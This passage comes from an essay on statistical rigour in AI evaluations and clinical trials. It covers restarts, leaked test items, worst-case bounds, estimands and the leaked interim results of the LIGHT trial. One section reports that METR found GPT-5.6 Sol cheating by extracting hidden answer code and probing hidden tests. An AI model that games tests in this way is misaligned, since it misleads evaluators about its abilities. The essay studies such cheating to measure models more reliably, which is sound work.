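Readers then need proof of what prompted the change. *Multi-Stage Registration* describes a researcher who honestly reports several changes, some of which he made before any analysis. He still loses the confirmatory label, because an ordinary preregistration has no way to document when and why he made them. The paper proposes registering the study in stages, so that each change has its own dated record. An evaluator can do this by timestamping an amendment during the halt, before anyone opens the scores. According to *Best Laid Plans*, most deviations from preregistrations in psychology go unreported or are reported unsystematically.

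### How much the decision-makers already know

A date alone doesn't show what people knew when they made a change. Peer Community In Registered Reports grades studies by how far the data could already have influenced the researchers. The platform reviews Registered Reports, a publication format in which reviewers assess a study on its plan rather than its results. The examples in the last column adapt the platform's levels to the 400-item evaluation.

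| Level of bias control | What the researchers can know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The data don't exist yet | The model hasn't answered any items |
| 5 | The data exist, but the researchers can't reach them | An outside custodian holds the answers |
| 4 | The researchers could reach the data but certify that they haven't | The answers are on a shared server |
| 3 | The researchers hold the data but certify that they haven't looked | The answers are in an unopened file |
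| 2 | They have seen some of the data, but not the key variables | They know how long the answers are, but not the scores |
| 1 | They have seen key variables but haven't run the planned analyses | They have seen single items marked right or wrong, but no totals |

At levels 1 and 2, the platform also expects precautions such as a stricter threshold or a blinded analyst. In the 400-item evaluation, everyone knows the total and the score of each batch, so any new rule would fall below the lowest level. A replacement batch brings the data back to level 6, but the evaluator still remembers the first run's results. The evaluator should therefore keep the original pass mark and scoring program unless one of them was part of the problem.

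### Dropping a batch because of its score

The decision should be outcome-blind because even one well-chosen exclusion can distort a result. Suppose nothing has leaked and the model's true accuracy is 70 percent. By chance, the lowest of eight batches of 50 items will score about 9 points below that on average. If an evaluator always finds a reason to drop the lowest batch, the remaining seven will average about 1.3 points above the true accuracy. The chance of falsely passing the 350-item test then rises from 4.4 percent to roughly 11 percent.

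Dropping the highest batch lowers the average by the same amount. This can't help a weak model pass a test of high ability, so a claim of high ability that still passes is safe. But it can make a good model fail, and it would produce false positives if the evaluator were trying to show that accuracy is low. Removing the batch with 48 correct answers just because 48 is suspicious is therefore cautious only when the evaluator is trying to show that accuracy is high.

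If the people running the test already know the scores, an outsider has to decide whether to stop the analysis, as in a blinded quarantine review. Clinical trials give a similar task to a monitoring committee. If nobody suitable is available, the evaluator should report the result as exploratory, however reasonable the decision seems.

### How to count restarts

Voiding a run looks like the strictest choice, but an evaluator who can void freely can keep trying until a run succeeds. If each run has a 5 percent chance of a false positive and the evaluator voids every run that fails, the chance of at least one false positive in three runs is

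1 − 0.95³ = 0.143, or 14.3 percent

This counts the original run and two restarts. A third restart brings the chance to 18.5 percent.

The calculation assumes that chance affects each run independently, as it would with a replacement batch. If the evaluator reruns the same items on the same frozen model, the results will be similar, so a restart adds less risk. The calculation also assumes that whoever voided a run could have known how it was going. If a power cut stops a run before anyone sees an answer, the run that is eventually completed still has a 5 percent error rate.

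Outsiders usually can't check what anyone had seen before a restart, so there are good reasons to limit restarts in advance. An evaluator who allows up to three attempts can divide a 5 percent significance threshold by three and test each attempt at 1.67 percent. With 400 items, this raises the minimum passing score only from 296 to 300, and the evaluator can restart without having to convince anyone that the first run failed for reasons unrelated to its results.

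The count of attempts can be wrong. *Scientific Agents* (2026), which compares instructions written for particular scientific professions, used a program that stopped and relaunched tasks when a tool hung. The researchers found that one stored record per task doesn't prove there was only one attempt. They tried scoring the known relaunches as zero, but they couldn't reconstruct attempts that had left no trace. Evaluation software should therefore write an attempt number to the log before it sends the first question.

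*Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks* (2026), a study of software that connects AI agents to outside tools, discloses five excluded runs before the one it reports. Four stopped during data collection. The fifth finished, but a faulty conversion program then rejected valid data. After each correction to the software, the researchers locked the new version and restarted in full with the same tasks and thresholds. They also report that a broad search of their files exposed fragments of the excluded runs. They stopped looking, recorded the incident and say they did not use what they saw. The study reports exact counts for a fixed set of cases and no p-values, so the restarts could not inflate a 5 percent false-positive rate, but readers still need the history to judge whether the sixth run was chosen for its results.

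A useful disclosure covers every attempt, including those that produced nothing. For each one, it should give:

- when the attempt started and how far it got
- why it stopped, and whether the cause could depend on the model's answers
- what results anyone had seen by then
- what changed before the next attempt, including the items, the model version, the software and the pass mark

The number of attempts belongs next to the p-value, because a reader who sees only "p = 0.03" will assume that there was one.

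### The nano-quadrotor study restarts every seed

Shulman restarted his drone study twice. The first version used ten training seeds, and leakage appeared to have a large effect. An independent review then found several faults, including that the two groups of networks had training sets of different sizes and that Shulman had added seeds after seeing results. He treated that version as exploratory, wrote a new protocol and committed to 20 unused seeds, numbered 100 to 119.

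The second fresh start came during the confirmatory run. After timing one partial run, Shulman changed the software to keep the flight data in memory, which should affect only how fast the software ran. He recorded the change as an amendment, restarted all 20 seeds and used only the results from the restarted runs. According to the paper, nobody had looked at a scientific metric before the change.

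Readers have to take his word for that, but the restart gave him little opportunity to cheat. The seeds and the data stayed the same, so the second attempt should have produced almost the same numbers as the first would have. Shulman also reported a negative result, which is further evidence against cheating. The plan required leakage to reduce the prediction error at one second by at least 10 percent, with a 95 percent interval for the change entirely below zero. The error fell by 12.1 percent, from 0.299 to 0.262 metres, but the interval ran from −0.0735 to +0.0011 metres, missing the target by about a millimetre. The intervals at 0.5 and 2 seconds were below zero, but under the plan they couldn't make up for a failure at one second.

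Shulman could have kept the partial run and argued that a change in speed was harmless. He would probably have been right, but restarting used only computer time and meant that readers didn't have to judge that argument.

### SPECFORM and its three repeated samples

Panossian faced a similar choice in SPECFORM, the study of how a theory's layout affects the programs that language models write from it. After the abandoned seals, the final run changed one input of each program at a time in its first stage and two at once in its second. In the second stage, three of 640 program runs, each from a different sample, stopped because a routine check of the study's timestamp files took longer than 30 seconds. Panossian repeated those three runs.

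The sealed plan required each stage to meet 13 validity conditions, one of which was that every sample finished on its first attempt. If a stage failed any condition, it was invalid, and the plan prescribed a statement to publish that ended "No confirmatory scientific conclusion is drawn." The second stage met 12 of the 13, so the software marked it invalid. The registered analysis program wouldn't run on a stage marked invalid, so Panossian ran the analysis outside the registered launcher. The released files label it a "disclosed post-hoc repair analysis, not a registered confirmatory test", but the paper gives the second stage the registered verdict "not supported" and describes the stage as valid and complete.

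On the lenient reading, Panossian got the substance right. The check that timed out ran before the software had read anything about the sample, so the failures couldn't depend on the results. The programs were fixed, and rerunning the three samples as a test gave identical outputs, byte for byte. The hashes for the other 317 samples hadn't changed, and neither had the criteria. The repeats finished 17 minutes before the analysis of that stage, so by the study's own record nobody knew which way they would change the result. There was also little to gain, because the first stage had already failed and the overall hypothesis needed both stages to succeed.

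The strict reading starts from the plan, which settled validity first so that nobody could judge a fault after seeing the results. The decision to repeat the runs was made without knowledge of the results, but the decision to call the stage valid appears in a paper dated the day after the analysis, when the results were known. The paper argues that the failed condition only counts attempts and doesn't check the data. That is true, but the plan made no such distinction and required all 13 conditions to hold.

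The choice between a lenient and a strict reading affects the status of one result. In the second stage, labelled instructions made the two models' programs more alike on one measure (p = 0.00125). This was the only one of the study's 20 tests to pass a threshold corrected for the number of tests. It counts as a successful registered test within a failed stage on the lenient reading, but as an exploratory finding on the strict one.

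Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, took the strict course in a comparable case. They tested whether a grading program without internet access would reject correct software fixes that the official grader had accepted. In an extension to 63 more tasks, their plan required the reference solution to pass every control run, but on one task it failed one run out of three. They declared the whole extension inconclusive rather than drop the task or repeat the run. The task was one of two that had shown a rejection, so dropping it would have halved the count in the direction they had predicted.

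The strict reading is better for SPECFORM's label, even though the lenient reading is probably right about the data. If the second stage had supported the hypothesis, few sceptical readers would have accepted a reclassification made after the results were known, and the rule has to work the same way when the result is disappointing. But the rule was poor because it treated a slow timestamp check like a corrupted file. Lakens's account suggests that a fair report would state that the stage failed its registered validity rule, explain why the failure couldn't have affected the data, and present the analysis as a justified deviation instead of the registered verdict.

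## What can still be estimated from a partly compromised batch

In the 400-item evaluation, the evaluator can't reach a verdict from the registered test once the log shows that the developer opened one batch before the freeze. The 400 scored answers still contain information about the model's ability, but the conclusions they support depend on the estimand, and in particular on how it counts leaked items. The evaluator could accept the model's answer to a leaked item as it stands, treat the item as missing or mark it wrong, and each choice defines a different quantity to estimate.

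### Estimands in clinical trials

Statisticians who run drug trials have the same problem when a patient stops taking the drug or adds another one. They handle it with a framework from ICH E9(R1), a guideline that the International Council for Harmonisation, which aligns drug regulation across countries, completed in 2019. The FDA published the US edition, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, in 2021.

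The guideline introduces the term "intercurrent event" for something that happens after treatment starts and affects what a measurement means or whether it exists. Switching to another drug is an example, and investigators have to specify how it counts when they define the trial's question. Missing data are a separate problem that the statistician has to handle in the analysis. If a patient leaves the study, for example, the measurements needed to answer the question don't exist. The guideline describes five strategies for intercurrent events, each with a rough equivalent in AI evaluation.

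| Strategy | In a drug trial | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the patient's result whether or not they took extra medication | Count the answer as observed, whether or not the item leaked |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the result if extra medication had not been available | Estimate the score if nothing had leaked |
| Composite | Count a patient who stops because of side effects as a treatment failure | Count a run in which the agent cheated as a failure |
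| While on treatment | Use a dying patient's symptoms up to the time of death | Score the answer an agent had before it found the solution online |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would be able to tolerate the drug | Study only tasks on which the agent would not cheat |

The 400-item plan already uses a composite strategy for refusals and blanks, counting them as wrong, but it has no rule for leaked items. Since the claim is about items of this kind in general, the hypothetical strategy fits it best. This strategy estimates how accurate the model would have been if nobody had opened the batch, and one way to do that is to treat the leaked items as missing.

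A hypothetical strategy requires a precise scenario. The FDA text points out that "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication wasn't available or that the patient didn't need it. "If the agent had not cheated" is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the evaluator had closed the loophole, in which case the agent might have worked on the task and solved it. It could also mean that the agent found the task easy enough that it didn't use the loophole.

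The guideline also warns against comparing the patients who actually stopped one treatment with those who stopped another, because the two groups may contain different kinds of patients. Evaluators make the same mistake if they drop each agent's cheating runs and compare what is left. Suppose two agents can each solve the same 60 of 100 tasks. The first never cheats and scores 60 percent. The second cheats on 20 of the 40 tasks it can't solve. If the evaluator drops those 20 runs, the second agent scores 60 out of 80, or 75 percent, although it is no more capable than the first.

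The analogy with trials fits best when items leak during a run. An item that leaked into the training data is more like a patient who took the drug before joining the trial. The evaluator still has to decide how to count the item.

### Five results from the same answers

The registered claim is that the model's accuracy exceeds 70 percent. With the normal approximation, the test statistic for a score on n items is

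z = (score − 0.70) / √(0.70 × 0.30 / n)

For all 400 items, this is 0.055/0.0229, or 2.40. The other rows of the table use the same formula.

| How the 50 leaked items count | Correct | Score | z | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 302/400 | 75.5% | 2.40 | 0.008 |
| As missing (the clean subset) | 254/350 | 72.6% | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| All wrong | 254/400 | 63.5% | −2.84 | 0.998 |
| All right | 304/400 | 76.0% | 2.62 | 0.004 |
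| Replaced by a fresh batch with 36/50 | 290/400 | 72.5% | 1.09 | 0.14 |

None of these p-values is confirmatory, but they show how much depends on 50 items.

The clean subset gives the best estimate of the registered quantity from the original run. The evaluator shuffled the items before dividing them into batches and identified the leaked batch from an access log rather than from its score, so the other 350 items are still a random sample. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 77 percent. A p-value of 0.15 doesn't show that the model's accuracy is 70 percent or less, since 75 percent also fits the data well.

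Nearly all of the change in the p-value comes from the lower score. If the model had scored 75.5 percent on only 350 items, p would still have been about 0.012.

Removing items reduces the test's power, the chance that a model that deserves to pass will pass. If the true accuracy is 75 percent, removing 50 items cuts the power from about 72 to 66 percent. With the exact pass marks of 296 and 260, both figures are about 2 points lower. Losing half of the items would reduce the power to about 46 percent, and the evaluator would do better to write new items than to analyse the remaining ones.

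A replacement batch brings the test back to 400 items. In the example, the model gets 254 of the other 350 items right and 36 of the 50 new ones, for a total of 290. The pass mark is 296, so it needed 42 of the new items. Even a model with a true accuracy of 75 percent gets that many only about 9 percent of the time, so the model was unlikely to reach the pass mark with the replacement batch.

Before looking at the clean subset, the evaluator should decide whether to use a replacement batch. Adding new items only if the clean subset fails would raise the probability of a false positive from 4.4 to about 6 percent. The new items must also come from the same pool, and the model version must not change.

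### Bounds that assume nothing about the leaked items

The two rows that count all leaked items as wrong or right are worst cases. They use only the clean answers and assume nothing about how the model would have done on the leaked items without the leak. If f is the share of items affected and c is the accuracy on the clean ones, the score without the leak must lie between

(1 − f)c and (1 − f)c + f

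Here f is 0.125 and c is 0.726, which gives bounds of 63.5 and 76 percent. The gap between the bounds always equals f. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes this agnostic approach to missing data as the most credible, because the alternative, assuming that the missing results resemble the observed ones, may be hard to believe.

The bounds apply only to these 400 items. An evaluator who wants to generalize to other items of the same kind has to add sampling error, which widens the range by roughly 4 points at each end.

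The range is wider if the evaluator knows how many items leaked but not which ones. This is common because, as *STAMP Your Content* (2025) points out, benchmark owners can't identify the leaked examples. The paper's method reliably detects a leak when 40 percent of the items have leaked, but it tests the benchmark as a whole, so it can't identify which ones. If any 50 of the 400 items might have leaked, the evaluator can't exclude the affected answers. The leak could have changed as many as 50 answers from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, so the score without it could be anywhere from 63 to 88 percent.

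If even the number of leaked items is unknown, the bounds are useless. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of predictions about rare diseases, avoids them for this reason. Residual contamination of only about 6 percent would invalidate its comparison between a retrieval program and a leading language model, so the study draws no conclusion from that comparison. It also warns against removing leaked material for only one of the two systems, because that compares a lower bound with an upper bound.

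Horowitz and Manski (1995) made the general case for bounds in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*. Statisticians had designed estimators that errors in the data would not affect much. Horowitz and Manski objected that, under the same assumptions about errors, the data can often bound the quantity being estimated but don't determine a single value for it.

Bounds are too wide to be useful if they contain both the values that would support the claim and those that would not. In the example, they lie on both sides of 70 percent. To pass with every leaked item counted as wrong, the model would need 296 correct answers from the clean items alone:

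- With 4 leaked items, it needs 74.7 percent of the clean ones.
- With 20, it needs 77.9 percent.
- With 50, it needs 84.6 percent.
- With more than 104, it can't pass even with a perfect score on the rest.

According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953 and gave them up because the results were often so conservative.

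An evaluator can narrow the bounds by making assumptions that other people can check. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) derives narrower bounds from two kinds of assumption: a limit on the share of missing cases that could distort the result, and a known direction for the distortion. If the leak could only have helped the model, the two leaked items it got wrong would have been wrong without the leak too, and the upper bound falls from 76 to 75.5 percent. If the evaluator can also see from the log that the developer opened only ten of the questions, at most ten correct answers can be due to the leak, and the lower bound rises to 292 out of 400, or 73 percent.

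That still isn't enough for a pass, which would require at most six such answers. But 73 to 75.5 percent is a much more informative range than 63.5 to 76, and readers can see which assumptions produced it.

### When the clean items are easier or harder

In the example, the clean subset is a fair sample only because the leaked batch was random. Many leaks are selective. People may post the most memorable questions on a forum, or a developer may open the file on the topic where its model is weakest. Dropping the affected cases gives unbiased estimates only if the data are missing completely at random, as *Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of the Causal Effect Under Outcome-Independent MNAR Confounding* (2024) notes. For a test, this means that whether an item leaked is unrelated to its difficulty or any other characteristic.

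Suppose that the evaluator had instead sorted the items by type, with 200 one-step and 200 multi-step problems, and that all 50 leaked items were multi-step. The model gets 170 of the 200 one-step problems right (85 percent) and 84 of the 150 clean multi-step problems (56 percent). The total is again 254 out of 350, or 72.6 percent. But one-step problems are now 57 percent of the clean subset instead of half of it, so this score is too high. Weighting the two types equally gives

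0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.705

*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) uses the same method to compare AI agents on a stated mix of tasks. In a simulation with a known correct answer, weighting reduced the average error from 1.84 to 1.28 points.

Weighting needs clean items of every type. If all 200 multi-step problems had leaked, there would be no clean multi-step results to weight, and the evaluator would have to narrow the claim to one-step problems or rely on a model of the missing results. Weighting also assumes that within each type, the leaked items are as hard as the clean ones. If the 50 leaked problems were the hardest of the multi-step problems, the estimate of 70.5 percent would still be too high.

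Weighting can't make up for a small sample either. Huang examined all 45 pairs among the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified. Only one comparison depended on the choice of weights, while 39 were too close to call.

### Item difficulty models

An evaluator can adjust for difficulty item by item with a Rasch model, a method from educational testing. It gives each test taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and sets

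probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A test taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of getting it right. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 percent. The evaluator estimates the difficulty of all 400 items from other AI models' answers, and the tested model's ability from its answers to the 350 clean items. The evaluator then uses these estimates to calculate how many of the leaked items the model would probably have got right without the leak.

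The main assumption is that an item is equally difficult for all models of the same ability. A leaked item violates this assumption because it is easier for a model that has memorized the answer. Test designers respond by removing items that are harder for one group than for another of the same ability, then estimating ability again from the rest. When the test takers are AI models, the other models must not have seen the leaked items, or those items will look easier than they are.

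In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) applied such a model to the published answers of 47 AI models on four benchmarks. They had an original and a paraphrase of each item, which should be equally difficult for a model that hasn't memorized the original wording. But on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the most plausible ending for a short text, the rewording made the items harder, and even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. An evaluator who replaces leaked items with paraphrases could easily mistake such a drop for the effect of the leak.

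Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted the gap they found in a clean model. After this correction, models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test items scored an average of 18.7 points higher on the originals. Models trained only on the legitimate training data showed almost no difference.

The 47 public models ranked nearly the same whichever version Xiao and Cheng used, with a rank correlation of 0.997 and no model moving more than three places. This supports comparisons between models, but not a claim that accuracy exceeds 70 percent. A leak to a single developer can also change a ranking considerably. On GSM8K, one of the deliberately trained models fell 17 places when the researchers scored it on paraphrases.

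The main practical problem with a held-out batch is getting answers from other AI models. Sending the secret items to several commercial services would expose them to more developers. The evaluator can run models with public weights on their own computers, but may have only a few, many of them closely related. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) cites simulations in which small or clustered samples of models made estimates of item difficulty and rankings unstable. With only 50 leaked items from a shuffled pool, simply using the clean subset is probably better.

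### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

How evaluators treat compromised runs can make an even bigger difference in practice. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the "50 percent time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time.

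METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR's time horizon estimate depended on how it counted such attempts.

| How cheating attempts count | Time horizon | 95% interval |
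|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

The first and last rows correspond to the worst-case bounds in the 400-item example, but here the higher figure is at least 24 times the lower one. Estimates of time horizons this long depend on a few very long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. Weighting can't make up for the missing data, for the same reason that it can't estimate accuracy on multi-step problems if all of them have leaked.

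METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the goal is to estimate what a model achieves within the rules. By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes. But a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly, so the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours may understate its ability. For an evaluator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous, underestimating its ability is a more serious error than overestimating it.

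METR therefore relied instead on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks. This is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion depend partly on the developer's own measurements.

CAISI suggests that evaluators handle cheating according to how common it is. They can find and discard the affected runs if cheating is rare, or have the scoring system automatically mark such runs as failures if it is common. The METR case suggests that evaluators should also check where the cheating occurs, because discarding a few runs can matter a lot if they are the only runs on the longest tasks. Evaluators should also set the cutoff between rare and common in advance.

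### Counting every gap against the hypothesis

A preregistered worst-case rule needs no such cutoff. Bronder included one in his first preregistered study of whether Claude Opus 5 repeats false claims more often when they arrive as tool output than when they appear in ordinary text. If a trial produced no usable answer, for example because the model refused or replied in the wrong format, the rule counted the claim as not repeated if it came from the tool and as repeated if it came from ordinary text. Both choices work against the hypothesis. The difference between the two conditions had to pass a significance test and also remain positive after this adjustment.

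The study had no unusable trials, so the rule of counting them against the hypothesis did not change its result. In an earlier exploratory study, the model repeated the false claim in 14 of 24 trials with tool output and in none of the 22 usable trials with ordinary text. Two more text trials were unusable. Counting both as repetitions of the claim reduces the difference from 14 to 12 out of 24, which is still large.

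The rule worked well there because only 2 of 48 trials were unusable and the effect was large. In the 400-item evaluation, where the model is close to the pass mark, the rule would make it much less likely to pass. With ten leaked items counted as wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 75 percent would pass about 36 percent of the time instead of 70. With 50 leaked items, it would almost never pass. The rule therefore suits a few refusals or broken runs better than the loss of a whole batch. If a whole batch is lost, the evaluator should plan to use the clean subset or a replacement.

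Evaluators should count cheating runs as failures when they want to show that a model is highly capable, and as successes when they want to show that it falls below a danger threshold. With cheating runs counted as successes, METR's data could not have supported a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is short.

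## How clinical trials handle leaked interim results and broken blinding

Clinical trials have long dealt with broken secrecy, although what leaks from them is usually different from what leaks in AI evaluations. An AI evaluation may run in an afternoon, but a large drug trial takes years, and its results come in while doctors are still treating patients. People can therefore learn some of the results long before the trial ends.

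### Blinding and the data monitoring committee

A randomized trial assigns each patient at random to the drug or a comparison treatment, often a placebo (a dummy pill). The trial is double-blind if neither the patients nor the staff who treat and assess them know which treatment each patient is getting. Blinding keeps their expectations from influencing patients' care and how staff judge the outcome.

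Someone still has to compare the groups during the trial, in case the drug is causing deaths. Sponsors, the companies or agencies behind a trial, leave this to a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians. At planned points, called interim analyses, the committee receives the results so far and recommends whether to continue. In many trials a separate statistician prepares these results so that the sponsor's staff never see them. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, calls this arrangement controversial but an important protection.

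Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets (2018) say in *Data Monitoring Committees* that the data monitoring committee itself should know which group is taking the drug. In a trial of drugs for irregular heartbeat, the statisticians gave the committee results under coded labels and revealed which group was which only after 33 sudden deaths on the drugs and 9 on placebo. This may have delayed the decision to stop the trial. Committees with full access have also noticed swapped treatment codes in a report.

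Each extra look at the results, like a restart, gives another chance of a false positive. If a trial tests for a difference halfway through and again at the end, at the 5 percent level each time, the chance of at least one false positive is about 8 percent. Trials therefore require much stronger evidence at an early look. The LIGHT trial, described below, used a 99.7 percent confidence interval at the halfway point and planned a 95.6 percent interval for the end.

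Regulators want interim results to stay with the data monitoring committee (DMC). The FDA's final guidance on these committees, from 2006, says that interim data "should generally not be accessible by anyone other than DMC members", as quoted in *Maintaining confidentiality of interim data to enhance trial integrity and credibility* (Fleming, Sharples and colleagues, 2008). The FDA published a draft revision in February 2024. ICH, which issued the E9(R1) guideline on estimands, completed the main text of E6(R3), its general standard for running trials, in January 2025. It released a draft of E20, on trials whose design may change after an interim analysis, in June 2025.

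### Why interim results stay secret

Early results are unreliable, but people act on them anyway. At an interim point in the VALUE trial of two blood pressure drugs, 178 patients had died on valsartan and 141 on amlodipine, a relative risk of 1.25. By the end, 841 had died on valsartan and 818 on amlodipine, a relative risk of 1.02. Anyone who had seen the interim figures would have had good reason to avoid valsartan.

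Fleming, Sharples and colleagues describe two trials in which people acted on early results. In a trial of sorafenib for kidney cancer, interim data showed that the drug slowed the disease. Patients in the control group could then switch to it, so the trial no longer gave an interpretable answer about survival. In a trial of radiation before surgery for rectal cancer, the participating doctors routinely saw the interim results and lost interest when no trend appeared. The trial ended after only 125 patients, and other researchers had to run a new one.

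These examples were chosen to support the paper's case for secrecy, so they don't show how often a leak does harm. Lilford and other researchers raised a serious objection to secrecy in 2001. They asked why trial data should be secret at all, and argued that keeping patients ignorant uses them as a mere means to an end. Fleming, Sharples and colleagues reply that withholding unreliable data doesn't keep anyone ignorant, and that many patients join a trial because they want it to produce a reliable answer.

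The reply works well for the VALUE figures but is weaker if the interim data fully answer a question that patients care about. Three trials of keyhole surgery for colon cancer published short-term results, such as length of hospital stay, before anyone knew whether the operation affected long-term survival. Patients might reasonably want to know about the hospital stay. Keyhole surgery outside trials then became much more common, which Fleming, Sharples and colleagues take as a sign that surgeons had prejudged the main question. They may be right, but surgeons could have adopted the technique for other reasons.

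### The LIGHT trial of Contrave

Contrave is a weight-loss pill that combines naltrexone and bupropion. Earlier trials had found small increases in blood pressure and heart rate, so the FDA required its maker, Orexigen, to test whether it was safe for the heart. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) reports the resulting trial, LIGHT. LIGHT randomly assigned 8,910 overweight or obese patients at 266 US centres to Contrave or a placebo, and counted how many had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease.

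The main measure was the hazard ratio, the rate of these events on Contrave divided by the rate on placebo. Before approving Contrave, the FDA required Orexigen to rule out a hazard ratio of 2.0, a doubling of the risk, after about 87 events. The trial then had to continue to 378 events to rule out a ratio of 1.4.

The number of events matters because it determines the width of the confidence interval. With two groups of equal size, the upper end of a 95 percent interval is roughly

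observed ratio × e^(1.96 × 2/√events)

With 87 events the multiplier is about 1.52, so any observed ratio up to 1.31 would rule out 2.0. With 378 events it is about 1.22, so ruling out 1.4 requires an observed ratio of 1.14 or less.

Since the first result would arrive years before the second, the trial had a data access plan. A small team at Orexigen could see the first interim results to apply for approval. The company's business leaders, the doctors running the trial and everyone else involved would stay blinded, and the FDA agreed to keep the results confidential too.

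The first results, in November 2013, were very favourable to Contrave, and the FDA approved it in September 2014. By then the agency had learned that more than 100 people, including Orexigen's board of directors, had seen the results. It decided that LIGHT could no longer be used to rule out a ratio of 1.4, but encouraged the company to continue the trial.

On 3 March 2015, the data monitoring committee reviewed the second interim analysis and recommended that the trial continue with its interim results kept confidential. The same day, Orexigen published the first interim results in a filing about a new patent with the US financial regulator. The patent claimed a method of reducing cardiovascular risk and included the hazard ratio of 0.59, a 41 percent reduction in hazard. Orexigen's shares rose by more than 50 percent, according to The Medicine Maker. The FDA called the data "far too unreliable"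 to support any further conclusion about the drug's cardiovascular safety. Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets write that the financial regulator's rules did not formally require the disclosure. Their account is partly firsthand, since Fleming chaired the trial's monitoring committee.

The committee already knew that the early benefit had not lasted.

| Events included | Placebo | Contrave | Hazard ratio | Confidence interval |
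|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the planned total | 59 | 35 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.90 (95%) |
| Second quarter alone | 43 | 55 | about 1.29 | not given |
| First and second quarters | 102 | 90 | 0.88 | 0.57 to 1.34 (99.7%) |
| All events when the trial ended | 124 | 119 | 0.95 | 0.65 to 1.38 (99.7%) |

If Contrave's true effect was constant, a swing at least as large as the one between the first two quarters would occur about 1 percent of the time, by a rough calculation from the event counts. That figure overstates the evidence for a real change, because the swing attracted attention for its size. According to NEJM CardioExchange's *Diet Drug Study Crashes and Burns in the Wake of Leaked Results* (2015), Steven Nissen, who led the trial, said nobody could tell whether the early result had been lucky or long-term use was starting to cause harm.

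On 12 May 2015, the steering committee, the academic doctors in charge of the trial, recommended ending it. Nissen said the release had "made it impossible to complete the Light trial as originally intended". Orexigen and Takeda, which had taken over as sponsor, agreed. After six weeks of negotiations, the companies announced the end of the trial but left out the less favourable results, so the trial's leaders published those themselves. They worried that patients were taking Contrave in the mistaken belief that it protected the heart.

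### What LIGHT could no longer show

The final data seem to meet the second limit, because the upper end of the interval is 1.38, below the limit of 1.4. But Nissen and colleagues refuse to draw that conclusion, because the plan did not allow the trial to stop early for meeting the limit and only 243 of the 378 planned events had occurred.

The end of the trial was probably not independent of its results, although PACE-CME reports that the companies said they weren't ending it because of a finding of benefit or harm. A favourable early result led to the leak that ended the trial. Orexigen would hardly have applied for a patent on reducing cardiovascular risk if results from the first quarter of the trial had been unfavourable.

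Another reason for caution is that only 37.5 percent of the Contrave group and 26.3 percent of the placebo group were still taking their pills after a year. If most patients stop taking a harmful drug, the two groups will have similar results and the drug will look safe. For events that happened while patients were on the pills or within 30 days of stopping, the final hazard ratio was 0.99, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.87, which is far too wide to rule out 1.4.

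The trial's result on the first hurdle is still valid, because the planned analysis of 94 events that ruled out a doubling of the risk came before the public release. For the second hurdle, Nissen and colleagues concluded that a new trial was necessary and would take at least three to four years. Researchers could still use the LIGHT data for exploratory work. For example, *Extended-release naltrexone/bupropion is safe and effective among subjects with type 2 diabetes* is a later post hoc analysis of patients who were also taking certain diabetes drugs.

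### Was it necessary to end the trial?

Nissen told TCTMD that the steering committee didn't want to end LIGHT but had no choice. Other trials have continued after similar news. In 1998, a European trial reported that the drug betaseron slowed multiple sclerosis. A North American trial of the same drug was halfway through and had found no benefit. Its monitoring committee released no data and told the investigators only that completing the trial would be valuable. The trial finished on time, and the disease progressed in 36.0 percent of patients on the drug and 34.4 percent on placebo.

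During a trial of an antiviral drug for people with HIV, another trial reported a large benefit. The monitoring committee of the ongoing trial had a letter sent to patients and doctors saying that its own results so far did not support that finding. This trial also reached its planned end.

LIGHT was in a worse position because the leaked figures came from the trial itself and Contrave was already on sale, so patients who thought they were taking a placebo could ask their doctors for the real drug. But all the patients had joined by January 2013, so the leak couldn't affect recruitment. The steering committee based its decision on the damage it expected, and Nissen and colleagues cite the risk of prejudgment rather than any measured change in patients' behaviour.

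The strongest reason for ending the trial is that the FDA had already ruled it out as evidence on the second hurdle. Continuing would have added as many as 135 events to an analysis the agency would not accept for that purpose. The additional data could still have provided useful exploratory evidence about long-term harm, as the FDA had hoped.

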